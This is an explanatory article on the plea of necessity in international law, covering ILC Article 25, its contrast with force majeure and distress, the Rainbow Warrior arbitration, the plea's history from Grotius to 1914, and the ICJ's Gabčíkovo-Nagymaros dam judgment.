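# The plea of necessity in international law: when an emergency excuses breaching another state's rights

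## What the plea of necessity is, and how it differs from force majeure and distress

In international law, the plea of necessity is a state's claim that breaking an obligation was the only way to save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state argues that the emergency relieves it of responsibility for failing to comply, not that it complied. If the plea succeeds, conduct that would ordinarily be a wrong against another state does not count as one.

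The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, set out the modern text of the plea in Article 25 of its Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, accepted that the conditions in an earlier draft of Article 25 reflected customary law, which binds states through their settled practice.

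*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes the plea as a safety valve. International obligations are binding, but holding a state to them at any cost can have harsh results, and the law must sometimes be flexible to survive. In Manton's definition, the invoking state breaches an obligation it owes to a less imperilled state. That state bears the burden, though it may have done nothing to deserve it.

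The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns against confusing the plea of necessity with military necessity, a concept in the law of war. Certain rules of that law permit an act, such as destroying enemy property, only if the war makes it imperative.

### How a state becomes responsible

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to keep a canal open to its neighbour's ships, but the lock gates stay shut. This is an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to the canal state and breaches an obligation in force for that state at the time.

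A state acts only through people, so its responsibility depends on whose conduct is attributed to it. Under the International Law Commission's Articles, the conduct of every state organ is the state's own conduct, whether the organ is a parliament, a court, a ministry or a provincial office. This applies regardless of rank, and claims commissions after the Second World War attributed the acts of mayors and police officers to their states. If a canal ministry official shuts the gates in an official capacity, the act is attributed to the state even if the official disobeyed orders. The government also cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its constitution leaves canals to the provinces, because internal law is no defence to an international claim.

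A breach is conduct that falls short of what an obligation requires. It can be an omission, such as letting the channel silt up, and the obligation can come from a treaty, from custom or from a state's unilateral promise. Once the canal state has committed a wrongful act, it must end the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation for losses that can be measured in money, and satisfaction, such as an apology, for whatever those two leave unrepaired. The treaty stays in force throughout, so a state cannot end its obligation by paying for the breach.

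International lawyers call the duty to keep the canal open a primary rule, meaning a rule about what states must do. The rules on attribution, breach, excuses and reparation are secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what follows. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the ILC's project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart. Article 25 is a secondary rule, so it is not limited to any subject and can apply equally to a river treaty, a debt or a fishing limit. If the canal treaty permits closure during epidemics, closing the canal in an epidemic is not a breach and the government does not need the plea. States can also agree on special consequences for breaching a particular treaty, and those displace the general rules.

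### The six circumstances precluding wrongfulness

Necessity is one of six grounds on which, under the International Law Commission's Articles, conduct contrary to an obligation does not count as a wrong:

- Consent covers conduct that the other state validly agreed to, as long as the conduct stays within the limits of the agreement.
- Self-defence covers lawful measures that a state takes against an attack in conformity with the UN Charter.
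- Countermeasures are breaches, without the use of force, by which an injured state presses a wrongdoing state to stop and make reparation.
- Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply.
- Distress covers a state agent who has no other reasonable way to save the agent's own life or lives in the agent's care.
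- Necessity covers a breach that was the only way to save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

Consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on the other state having agreed to the act, attacked, or broken the law first. Force majeure, distress and necessity don't depend on the other state's conduct, so the acts they excuse can harm a blameless state.

The ILC describes all six as "a shield rather than a sword". They are defences to a claim for breach, but they do not end the obligation, and the state must resume performing it as soon as the circumstance has passed. A state that relies on one of them must prove it, often because only that state knows the facts. None of them excuses the breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on genocide, and the Articles leave open whether the invoking state must still compensate for the losses it caused.

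### Article 25, condition by condition

The provisions on the other five circumstances are worded affirmatively, so that the wrongfulness of an act "is precluded if" the stated facts exist. Article 25 is worded negatively. Necessity "may not be invoked" unless the act meets two conditions, and "in any case" not where either of two bars applies. The International Law Commission chose this form to mark the plea as exceptional and because it was concerned about abuse. It followed the model of Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which uses similar wording to restrict when states may leave a treaty because circumstances have changed. Under Article 25 the plea therefore fails by default, and a state must satisfy all four requirements, however strong its case on any of them.

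To see what each requirement involves, let the canal state close the canal because ships' crews are carrying a deadly disease inland.

The closure must protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". There is no fixed list of essential interests. Whether an interest qualifies depends on all the circumstances, and it may belong to the state, its people or the international community as a whole. States have relied on the plea to protect the environment and the safety of civilians, among other things, so the health of a population plausibly qualifies. The peril must be objectively established, and a fear that the disease might arrive some day is not enough. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the danger.

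Closing the canal must also be the "only way" to protect that interest. If inspecting crews at the canal mouth would keep the disease out, the plea fails, even if inspection costs more and is less convenient. The alternatives include cooperating with other states and acting through international organisations. The measure may go no further than the emergency strictly requires, so a government that needs to close the canal for a month cannot use the plea to excuse closing it for a year.

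Even a closure that passes those tests must not "seriously impair" an essential interest of the affected state, of any other state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. If the neighbour is landlocked and receives most of its grain through the canal, its people may go hungry, and the plea can fail even though the epidemic is real and closure is the only remedy. The ILC requires the competing interests to be weighed on a reasonable assessment, not just on the invoking state's own view.

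The two bars apply whatever the result of that weighing. Under the first, a state cannot plead necessity against an obligation that excludes the plea, expressly or by implication. A clause keeping the canal open "even in time of epidemic" would exclude it expressly. A rule made for the kind of emergency in question excludes it by implication, because of the rule's purpose. Under the second, the contribution bar, the government may lose the plea if its own neglect helped turn a local outbreak into an epidemic, even if it had no alternative to closing the canal.

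### A storm, a closed port and a canal

Force majeure and distress are the pleas most easily mistaken for necessity, since all three begin with an emergency. They differ in how much choice the state had, what it was trying to save, and how far its own part in causing the emergency counts against it.

If a military transport aircraft loses control in a storm and is blown across a border, its state can plead force majeure. Entering another state's airspace without permission is ordinarily a breach, but nobody on board decided to enter it. The interest at stake hardly matters, because there was no decision to justify. Compliance must be materially impossible, not just harder because of a political or economic crisis. The plea also does not cover accidents that proper care would have prevented. In 1906 a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice killed an American officer as his ship, the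 USS Chattanooga, entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. As the International Law Commission recounts, nobody meant to hit him, but the United States obtained reparation on the ground that the French officers in charge had not taken proper precautions.

Distress applies when, for example, the captain of a naval vessel enters a closed foreign port in a gale because the ship will otherwise founder with its crew. The captain could have stayed outside, so the entry, unlike the aircraft's drift, was not involuntary, but the danger left no real choice. Distress protects only the agent's own life or lives in the agent's care, so a captain who enters to save a valuable cargo cannot plead it. The standard is less strict than that for necessity. The captain must have had no other *reasonable* way to save those lives, whereas Article 25 requires that the act be the only way. The plea excuses the entry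 and little else, so the captain must still report the ship's arrival to the port authorities. It is also unavailable if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, as when a nuclear submarine with a serious breakdown threatens to contaminate the port where it seeks refuge.

States have tended to dispute the facts of distress rather than the principle. When British naval vessels entered Icelandic waters in December 1975, Britain said they were sheltering from severe weather. Iceland replied that the vessels had come to provoke an incident, but did not dispute that ships in genuine distress could enter.

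Distress and force majeure can be hard to tell apart. If the pilot in the storm still has control and steers across the border to escape, the plea is distress. The ILC concedes that it is not always clear which plea applied in the older incidents involving aircraft.

The canal case differs from both because the government has time to deliberate and could keep the canal open, yet chooses to close it. Lives are at stake here too, but they are those of a whole population, and the ILC treats such general emergencies under necessity. The conditions are stricter than for the pilot or the captain because the state freely chooses to put its own interest ahead of a neighbour's right.

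The same reasoning shapes the rules on emergencies that a state brings on itself. Force majeure and distress are unavailable if the situation "is due", alone or in combination with other factors, to the state's conduct. The ILC explains that merely contributing to force majeure does not meet that test, so a state can still rely on the plea if it acted in good faith and only hindsight shows that it made a mistake. Article 25 is worded more strictly, barring necessity if the state "has contributed" to the situation. The ILC's commentary requires that contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", although the article read literally would cover even a trivial one. Since the commentary also requires a substantial role before a state loses force majeure, the two tests are closer than their wording suggests. The difference still matters in the canal example,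 where poor sanitation at the state's own docks could defeat the plea of necessity if it was one serious cause of the epidemic among several, even if the epidemic was not "due" to it.

### The Rainbow Warrior arbitration

The leading case on distress arose from the sinking of the Rainbow Warrior, a ship of the environmental group Greenpeace. On 10 July 1985 two explosive devices sank it in Auckland Harbour, and Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. France later confirmed that agents of its external security service had sunk the ship under orders. Two of the service's agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, pleaded guilty in New Zealand to manslaughter and wilful damage and received ten-year sentences. The two governments then asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling. His decision of July 1986, which appears in the published award, the United Nations' *Case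 concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), required France to apologise, pay 7 million US dollars and keep the two officers for three years at a military facility on Hao, an isolated island in French Polynesia. They could not leave "for any reason" unless both governments consented. France and New Zealand wrote these terms into an agreement.

Neither officer served the full three years. In December 1987 France flew Mafart to Paris after an army doctor reported that he needed examinations unavailable on Hao. In May 1988 it brought Prieur home because she was pregnant and her father was dying. New Zealand had not consented to either removal, and neither officer returned to Hao.

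The three arbitrators first had to decide which body of law governed excuses for breaching a treaty. According to the award's text in Justia's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)*, New Zealand argued that the treaty was clear and that the law of treaties has its own closed list of grounds for not performing one. France answered that the consequences of a breach belong to the law of state responsibility. The tribunal applied both, using the law of treaties to decide whether the agreement was in force and whether France had broken it, and the law of state responsibility to decide whether anything excused the breach and what remedy was due. If New Zealand had won this point, distress and necessity would be of little use to a state that has broken a treaty.

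A French diplomatic note had called Mafart's illness a case of force majeure. The tribunal rejected that quickly, because force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility and keeping him on the island was not impossible. For distress, according to the International Law Commission's summary of the award, France had to show three things:

1. There were very exceptional circumstances of extreme urgency, involving medical or other elementary considerations, which New Zealand promptly recognised afterwards or which France could clearly demonstrate.
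2. France restored the original situation, with the officer back on Hao, as soon as the emergency was over.
3. France made a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent under the 1986 agreement.

A majority accepted the plea for Mafart's removal. The threat to his health was real and might have been imminent, though perhaps not a threat to his life, and the New Zealand doctor who examined him in Paris did not deny the danger. In February 1988 that doctor and a British specialist reported that Mafart could return to Hao. France instead relied on its own military physicians, who had declared him unfit to serve overseas, and did not send him back. The tribunal held that the plea no longer applied once the reasons for removing him had disappeared, and that France was in breach from then on.

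France justified Prieur's removal by pointing to her need for medical examinations during pregnancy and her wish to see her father before he died. The tribunal found that neither she nor the child had been in danger of death at any stage, and that excellent medical facilities were close by. It held that both her removal and her continued absence were breaches.

The plea of distress that the ILC adopted in 2001 is narrower than the one that helped France. The tribunal had apparently been willing to accept a serious risk to health, but the ILC confined distress to threats to life because it saw no obvious place to set a lower limit. On that wording, even Mafart's removal might not have qualified. The arbitrators were not sure in 1990 that necessity existed as an excuse, and they called the ILC's draft article on it "controversial".

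## How the plea developed from self-preservation to Article 25

The plea of necessity, which the Rainbow Warrior arbitrators doubted in 1990, grew out of the idea, more than three centuries older, that someone in desperate need may take what belongs to another. The first writers to set out this idea attached conditions, but governments later invoked it without them, most notoriously in 1914. The ILC had to decide whether to keep a plea with that history.

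### Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel

Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, described a "right of necessity" in his 1625 treatise on war and peace. He thought the laws of private property contain an unstated exception. In an extreme emergency, goods return to the common stock they first came from, and a person in need may use them. When provisions run low on a long voyage, those who have food must share it, and a householder may pull down a neighbour's building to stop a fire. Grotius also applied the principle to states, such as a state at war that occupies neutral territory.

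Manton stresses how narrow this right was. Grotius called it "a kind of permission" and not a full right. The person in need first had to try every other remedy, including appealing to a magistrate and asking the owner. The right did not hold against an owner in equal need, and whoever took the goods had to return or replace them if possible. In 1672 the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf added that the danger must not be the taker's own fault, and that nobody may destroy something to save a thing worth less. Article 25 has similar rules, which bar the plea if the state contributed to the emergency and protect other states' essential interests, though Pufendorf was writing about individuals and their property.

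Emer de Vattel, a Swiss diplomat, applied the idea directly to nations in 1758. Robert Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012) quotes a passage in which Vattel allows a nation with no food to make its better-supplied neighbours sell it some at a fair price, and to take the food by force if they refuse. The nation could take it only if it had no other means and the neighbour was not in the same need, and it had to pay if it could. Vattel also thought that every treaty contains an unstated exception for cases where performing it would conflict with a nation's duties to itself.

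### The Neptune and the Anglo-Portuguese dispute

Lawyers soon applied these conditions to real claims. Britain, short of food and at war with France, seized the cargo of the Neptune, an American ship taking foodstuffs to French ports. It paid the invoice price plus ten per cent, but the owners wanted the higher price the cargo would have fetched in France. In 1797 a mixed commission under the Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States upheld their claim. Commissioner Pinkney, citing Grotius, accepted that extreme necessity could justify such a seizure. He rejected the plea because Britain could have attracted food by paying bounties to traders, and he would have required the market price even if no alternative had existed. Commissioner Trumbull also found that Britain had not exhausted its other means.

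Two later episodes never reached a tribunal. In 1829 Mexico, expecting a Spanish attack, stopped ships from leaving port so that no news would reach the Spanish fleet at Havana. It detained the British vessel Chichester. Herbert Jenner, a legal adviser to the British government, concluded that Mexico had acted lawfully, because the embargo was the only way to keep the information from the enemy.

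In 1832 Portugal took British-owned property to supply troops putting down a rebellion, although a treaty obliged it to protect that property. Jenner, this time citing Vattel, advised that the treaty was not so "stubborn and unbending" as to rule out measures indispensable "to the safety, and even to the very existence of the State". He said the necessity had to be "imminent and urgent". His two opinions carry some weight, although they are not judgments, because he was telling his own government that the state it was complaining about had a good defence.

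### The Caroline

In 1837 British forces crossed into New York, attacked the Caroline, an American-owned vessel carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada, and set it on fire. They let it drift towards Niagara Falls. According to Sloane, the raid killed and injured several Americans. The British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, relied on the "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The two governments closed the matter in an exchange of letters in 1842. They agreed that an overpowering necessity could suspend the duty to respect another state's territory, but only for the shortest possible time. They did not agree on whether the raid had met that standard.

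Lawyers usually cite the Caroline as a case on self-defence, but the International Law Commission (2007) says in its published commentary on Article 25 that it "really involved the plea of necessity". Manton leaves it out of the plea's history, arguing that nineteenth-century law did not prohibit war, so a state that used force needed no legal excuse. This argument is incomplete, because in 1842 the British and American governments both treated respect for territory as a binding principle and discussed when exceptions were allowed. The incident is still a poor guide to the modern plea, since the UN Charter now governs the use of force.

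### Self-preservation and the invasion of Belgium

By the nineteenth century many writers ranked self-preservation first among the "fundamental rights" of states. Governments were already relying on it without the limits that Grotius and Vattel had set. In 1807 Britain feared that Napoleon would seize the Danish fleet, and asked Denmark to hand the ships over for safekeeping. When Denmark refused, the British shelled Copenhagen, killed hundreds of people and took the fleet, calling the attack necessary for the nation's self-preservation. Roberto Ago, who later drafted the ILC's article on necessity, listed other cases in which states had used the word "necessity" to justify forcible interventions, including Austria's annexation of Krakow in 1846 and Japan's occupation of Korea in 1904.

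Manton argues that such claims were political and had nothing to do with the legal doctrine. But Jenner also began from self-preservation, which he called a nation's "first and paramount duty", so the vocabulary alone doesn't distinguish the political claims from the legal doctrine. His opinions differed from those claims because he checked whether the measure was the only one available. A government that claims to be the sole judge of its own necessity rules out any such check by others. The legal scholar Georg Schwarzenberger wrote in 1955 that an absolute right of self-preservation would make the rest of international law optional.

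Germany's invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 became the standard example. A treaty obliged Germany to respect Belgium's neutrality. On 4 August the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, conceded in the Reichstag that the invasion was contrary to international law, but said that Germany was in a state of self-defence and that "necessity knows no law". He later dismissed the neutrality treaty as a "scrap of paper".

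The International Law Commission strictly limits the modern plea to prevent abuse, and calls Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914 "perhaps the classic case" of such abuse. The German Chancellor admitted the breach but treated necessity as the end of the legal argument, not as a defence with conditions that Germany had to meet. Writers have since doubted that the threat to Germany was real. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal rejected a similar argument that invading Denmark and Norway had been necessary and that Germany's own judgment on the point was conclusive.

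### Ago's report and draft Article 33

These abuses turned many writers against the doctrine, and the ILC approached it warily. F. V. García Amador was its first special rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts on a topic) on state responsibility, and his 1958 draft dealt only with injuries to foreigners and put necessity and force majeure in one sentence. But it already required the state to face a grave and imminent peril to a "vital interest", to have no other means of countering it, and not to have provoked it.

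Ago developed most of the rest of the plea in an addendum to his eighth report, in 1980. He separated it from self-preservation, arguing that a state pleading necessity is explaining why it failed to respect another state's right, rather than asserting a right of its own. He also widened the plea to protect an "essential interest" of the state, not only its survival.

Ago replied to those who feared abuse that opponents and supporters of the plea were closer than they seemed. The opponents had in mind armed interventions, which the UN Charter now regulates, and the supporters also wanted strict conditions. He also thought that leaving the plea out would not get rid of it: "If driven out of the door it would return through the window", distorting other concepts. Ago was the first to call necessity a "safety-valve" in this setting, an image Manton takes up.

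The International Law Commission (ILC) debated draft Article 33 in June 1980. The day before the ILC's *1618th Meeting* (1980), one member wanted to add a paragraph preserving the duty to make good the damage. The ILC adopted the draft article on first reading that year without that paragraph.

### Objections in the Sixth Committee

Members of the ILC sit as individual experts. Governments respond to their drafts in the Sixth Committee, the legal committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1980) records the reactions of the United States and the United Kingdom on 17 November. Both accepted that the draft should deal with necessity but wanted changes.

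The American delegate, Robert Rosenstock, agreed with Brazil that the negative wording was perhaps a mistake, since no other article in the chapter used it. He asked whether a state should lose the plea if its contribution to the emergency had been relatively minor, and what would happen if the injured state had contributed too. He considered judicial settlement essential because the invoking state could not be the only judge of its own necessity.

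Sir Ian Sinclair, for the United Kingdom, welcomed the negative wording as a protection against abuse. He worried most about the clause that barred the plea where a treaty "explicitly or implicitly" excluded it. A reader could take this to mean that necessity never excuses the breach of a treaty, so he proposed deleting the two adverbs or requiring a "necessary and inescapable implication". Sinclair also doubted that necessity removed wrongfulness altogether. In the debt cases the ILC had cited, a state could at most suspend payment while the emergency lasted.

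### What changed between 1980 and 2001

James Crawford, the last special rapporteur on the topic, revised the article in the ILC's second reading and kept most of Ago's structure.

| Point | Draft Article 33 (1980) | Article 25 (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "State of necessity" | "Necessity", to avoid confusion with the other sense of "state" |
| Starting point | The plea "may not be invoked" unless its conditions are met | Unchanged |
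| Interest protected | An essential interest "of the State" | "An essential interest", which may also be that of the international community |
| Danger | "Grave and imminent peril" | Unchanged |
| Alternatives | The act was the "only means" | The act is the "only way" |
| Interests the act must not seriously impair | An essential interest of the state to which the obligation was owed | An essential interest of any state to which it is owed, or of the international community as a whole |
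| Peremptory norms | A bar within the article | A separate Article 26, covering all six circumstances |
| Obligations that exclude the plea | A treaty that does so "explicitly or implicitly" | Any international obligation that does so |
| Contribution | The state "has contributed to the occurrence of the state of necessity" | The state "has contributed to the situation of necessity" |

The first change about interests widens the plea, because a state can now plead necessity to protect something that belongs to everyone, such as the environment beyond its borders. The second narrows it, because the state must also avoid serious harm to the international community as a whole, and not only to the state whose rights it breaches. Crawford made the second change to take account of obligations that a state owes to that community, which the ICJ had recognised in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment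 of 1970.

The International Law Commission addressed only some of the 1980 objections. It kept the negative wording that Rosenstock disliked, and dealt with his point about minor contributions in the commentary rather than the article. It removed the two adverbs Sinclair objected to, but an obligation can still exclude the plea implicitly. Article 25 does not cover the case Rosenstock raised of an injured state that had helped to cause the emergency.

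### Did the ILC codify custom or make it?

Article 25 binds states only so far as it reflects custom, which requires a general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. The ILC's task is both to codify existing law and to develop it, and it is often hard to tell which an article does. In its commentary on necessity, the ILC concluded cautiously that states and tribunals had accepted the plea in principle "or at least not rejected" it, and that "on balance" the evidence supported it.

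Sloane objects first to what he calls "institutional circularity". In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, the ICJ relied on the ILC's draft to accept the plea as custom. The ILC then cited the ICJ in support of Article 25, and in 2004 the ICJ relied on Article 25. The ICJ never examined what states had actually done. Manton shares this criticism, and adds that Crawford told the ILC in 1999 that its draft had survived "no doubt because" the ICJ had approved it almost word for word. Manton nevertheless thinks that state practice supports the ICJ's conclusion.

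Sloane examines the same practice and finds an older, narrower plea, which he calls classical necessity. It applied when obeying the law would endanger the state's existence or security, and it excused the breach only temporarily. He concludes that Article 25 added the broad category of "essential interest" and the comparison of that interest with the interests of other states. He also reports that no international tribunal upheld a plea of necessity before the twenty-first century. In his view, Article 25 is therefore partly, if not substantially, new law.

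Manton replies that states always exaggerated when they said their "existence" was at stake. Britain's existence was not at risk when it took the Neptune's cargo, nor was Portugal's when it fed its troops from British property. States were protecting important interests, so Ago's "essential interest" described what they had already been doing. Manton also counts what governments argue in court as state practice. A custom can rest on the practice of fairly few states if little practice contradicts it, and opposing states repeatedly disputed the facts but not the principle.

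A dispute over an Ottoman debt tests both accounts. The Ottoman Empire owed Russia an indemnity after the war of 1877–78, paid it late, and refused to pay interest for the delay, pleading financial distress. The arbitrators called the plea force majeure, but Sloane and Manton both regard it as closer to necessity. Russia conceded that a state might not have to perform a treaty obligation if doing so would be "self-destructive". In 1912 the tribunal accepted this principle but rejected the plea because the empire could have borrowed the roughly six million francs at issue.

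The tribunal asked whether payment would endanger the Ottoman Empire's existence "or seriously compromise its internal and external situation". Sloane takes the award to mean that only a threat to the state's existence would suffice, and thinks Turkey might well have won under Article 25. But the second half of the test comes closer to Article 25's "essential interest" than Sloane allows.

The pleadings in a 1939 case support Manton more. Greece had failed to pay two arbitral awards to a Belgian railway company, and Belgium sued in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. Counsel for Greece argued that a state need not pay a debt if doing so would jeopardise its essential public services. Belgium's counsel replied that his government "would no doubt be in agreement" on the principle. Sloane concedes that this exchange may be the best evidence for the lower threshold,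 though he points out that Greece also told the court that its existence was at stake. The International Law Commission goes too far in saying that the court "implicitly accepted" the principle, because the court held that Greece's capacity to pay was outside the case.

Sloane's report that no tribunal had upheld the plea is also questionable. After Venezuela's civil war of 1898–1902, a French railway company claimed money the government had failed to pay. The umpire of a French-Venezuelan commission rejected the claim for those debts, reasoning that Venezuela's "own preservation was paramount" and that its treasury was empty. Sloane reads the award as a rejection of necessity, and Manton as an acceptance of it. The umpire's words support Manton's reading, but they also fit Sloane's classical plea because they concern a state fighting for survival.

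Manton's and Sloane's claims are partly compatible. Manton argues that *some* plea of necessity is part of customary international law, but accepts that the content of each condition in Article 25 is less settled. Sloane accepts that a narrow plea existed, but denies that it was the one in Article 25. The precedents support a plea for grave emergencies when no other means remain, and they give Manton reasonable grounds for extending it beyond threats to the state's survival.

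These disputes offer much less support for the rule that the act must not seriously impair another state's essential interest. No tribunal or government in them rejected the plea because the other state stood to lose too much. Some early writers did weigh the competing interests, however. Grotius and Vattel denied the right of necessity against an owner in equal need, and Pufendorf compared the value of the goods, so Sloane overstates the point when he finds no trace of such weighing in the early writers.

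## The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dam case

In 1997 the ICJ applied the ILC's 1980 draft to Hungary, which had pleaded necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. The court accepted that the plea exists in customary law and that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest, but it rejected almost everything else in Hungary's case, and the plea failed.

### The 1977 treaty

The Danube crosses a plain of gravel and sand below Bratislava, and for much of this stretch it forms the border between Hungary and what was then Czechoslovakia. The Szigetköz, an area of wetlands and side channels, lies on the Hungarian side. On 16 September 1977 the two states signed a treaty to build dams, locks and power plants along this stretch. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) quotes the treaty's description of the works as a "single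 and indivisible operational system". The states would share the costs, the electricity and the ownership of the main structures equally. They wanted power, easier navigation and flood protection, but the treaty also obliged them to protect water quality, nature and fishing.

A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold the river back in a reservoir of 60 square kilometres and divert most of its water into a canal on Czechoslovak territory. The main power plant, on that canal at Gabčíkovo, would have a capacity of 720 megawatts. It would run mostly in "peak mode", storing water for much of the day and releasing it through the turbines when demand for electricity was highest. Because these releases would make the river rise and fall downstream, a second dam at Nagymaros, also in Hungary, would even out the flow and generate a further 158 megawatts. The canal could carry 4,000 cubic metres of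 water a second, while the detailed plan reserved only 50 for the old riverbed, or 200 when needed in the growing season.

### Hungary stops work

Construction began in 1978. In 1983, at Hungary's request, the two states postponed the works by four years. On 6 February 1989, again at Hungary's request, they brought completion forward by 15 months.

Three months later, on 13 May 1989, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros and ordered new studies after intense criticism of the project at home. In June it assured Czechoslovakia that it would finish its share of the Gabčíkovo works, but in July it also suspended preparations for closing the river at Dunakiliti. On 27 October it abandoned the Nagymaros dam. The Dunakiliti dam was by then about 90 per cent complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85 per cent. At Nagymaros, builders had put up only dykes and a temporary enclosure for the construction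 site.

Hungary's deputy prime minister explained the suspension in a letter of 24 June. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had found that it lacked "adequate knowledge of the consequences of environmental risks". It considered the risk of building to the original plan unacceptable, but said that nobody could be certain the harm would occur.

Czechoslovakia offered to negotiate ecological guarantees, to limit or give up peak operation, and to extend the Nagymaros deadline by 15 months so that Hungary could complete its studies. It made these offers on the condition that Hungary start closing the river at Dunakiliti. Hungary refused to dam the river until the guarantees were in place, and proposed a new treaty without Nagymaros or peak operation.

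### Czechoslovakia diverts the river

Czechoslovakia had a nearly finished power plant but no water to run it. It chose a plan called Variant C, which it could carry out without Hungary. At Čunovo, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, both banks of the Danube were in Czechoslovakia, so engineers could dam the river there and send its water into the canal.

Work on Variant C began in November 1991. Hungary protested, and on 19 May 1992 it gave notice that it would terminate the 1977 treaty six days later. On 23 October Czechoslovakia began closing the riverbed with barges, stones and concrete. It diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal.

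Slovakia became independent on 1 January 1993 and took over Czechoslovakia's part in the dispute. That April, Hungary and Slovakia agreed to ask the ICJ whether Hungary had been entitled to stop work in 1989, whether Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build and operate Variant C, and what legal effect Hungary's notice of termination had.

### Hungary's "state of ecological necessity"

Hungary argued that the original project would have damaged groundwater, river life and drinking water. It said the old riverbed would have held so little water that the water table would have fallen across most of the Szigetköz. The Danube would have drained the groundwater instead of feeding it, and stagnant water from the reservoir would have seeped in to replace the lost groundwater. Sand would have clogged the old riverbed and cut off most of the side channels, and the plants and animals that depended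 on them would have died out.

The danger at Nagymaros was to Budapest's water supply, two-thirds of which came from wells beside the river. Gravel and sand in the riverbank filter the water before it reaches these wells. Hungary said the dam would have eroded the riverbed downstream, lowering the water level and thinning or destroying this natural filter.

Slovakia replied that Hungary had exaggerated these dangers and had assumed the most extreme way of running the plant. The two states had never agreed on the rules for peak operation. They had changed the project several times since 1977 and could have changed it again by sending more water down the old riverbed or building underwater weirs to feed the side channels.

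Slovakia also argued that only the law of treaties could excuse a failure to perform a treaty, as New Zealand had argued in the Rainbow Warrior arbitration. The court disagreed and, like the arbitrators in that case, applied both the law of treaties and the law of state responsibility. Hungary denied that it had suspended the treaty, saying it had only stopped certain works. The court rejected this argument because Hungary, by pleading necessity, had implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful, and had even conceded that it would still owe compensation.

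### How the court applied the conditions

Hungary and Slovakia agreed that the International Court of Justice should apply the conditions in draft Article 33. The court accepted these conditions as customary law and added that Hungary was not the sole judge of whether it had met them.

Essential interest was the only condition for necessity that Hungary clearly met. The court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for its natural environment in the region related to an essential interest. It relied on the ILC's commentary, which lists grave danger to the ecology of a state's territory as an example.

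Hungary had to prove that a real, grave and imminent peril existed in 1989. The court held that serious uncertainty about the project's effects could not establish one. It accepted that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary's evidence did not show such a peril.

The court considered the risks upstream and downstream of the Nagymaros dam separately. The dangers from the upstream reservoir were long-term and uncertain, because they depended on how far the plant ran in peak mode, and the two states had not yet settled the operating rules. Downstream, the threat to Budapest's wells was potentially more serious and more pressing. But before 1980, dredging for building materials had already lowered the riverbed there to the depth required by the treaty. Much of the harm Hungary feared had therefore happened years earlier, from a cause other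 than the dam.

In the Gabčíkovo sector, Hungary accepted that most of the damage would come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. The court also quoted the Academy committee's report of June 1989, which said that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. Because the report called for completing the works to measure their effects, it was poor evidence that Hungary had to stop them.

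Even if the risks were serious, the court found that breaching the treaty was not Hungary's only means of dealing with them. Hungary could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current carried away, or treated river water for Budapest. Treatment would have cost more, but the court held that cost was not decisive. In the Gabčíkovo sector, Hungary had some control over how much water went to the canal, the old riverbed and the side channels, because the Dunakiliti dam stood on its territory. The treaty also let either state take more than its planned share of water if it accepted less electricity. Negotiations that might have changed the project were still under way when Hungary abandoned Nagymaros.

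The court added that even if Hungary had proved the emergency, it could not have relied on necessity, because it had helped cause the emergency "by act or omission". Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. In 1983 it asked for a delay, mainly for economic reasons. In 1989 it asked to speed the work up, then stopped it three months later.

The court did not say which of these acts counted as the contribution. Signing the treaty can't be enough on its own, because every state that breaks a treaty has first agreed to it. The February 1989 request is stronger evidence against Hungary, which by its own account already had much better scientific knowledge by then. But the request is better evidence that Hungary was inconsistent than that it created an ecological danger.

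**Serious impairment of the other state's interests.** The court did not examine this condition because the plea had already failed. It did not weigh Hungary's interest in protecting the Szigetköz and Budapest's water against Czechoslovakia's interest in electricity, navigation and the money it had spent. It also did not decide whether Czechoslovakia had contributed to the emergency by neglecting its own environmental duties, as Hungary alleged.

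The judges held by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works. The Hungarian judge, Géza Herczegh, dissented.

### Why the treaty stayed in force

Hungary also used necessity to justify ending the treaty in 1992. It argued that a temporary emergency had become permanent once Czechoslovakia went ahead with Variant C. The International Court of Justice held that necessity does not justify terminating a treaty, even when the plea succeeds. The treaty may be "dormant" while the emergency lasts, but it continues to exist.

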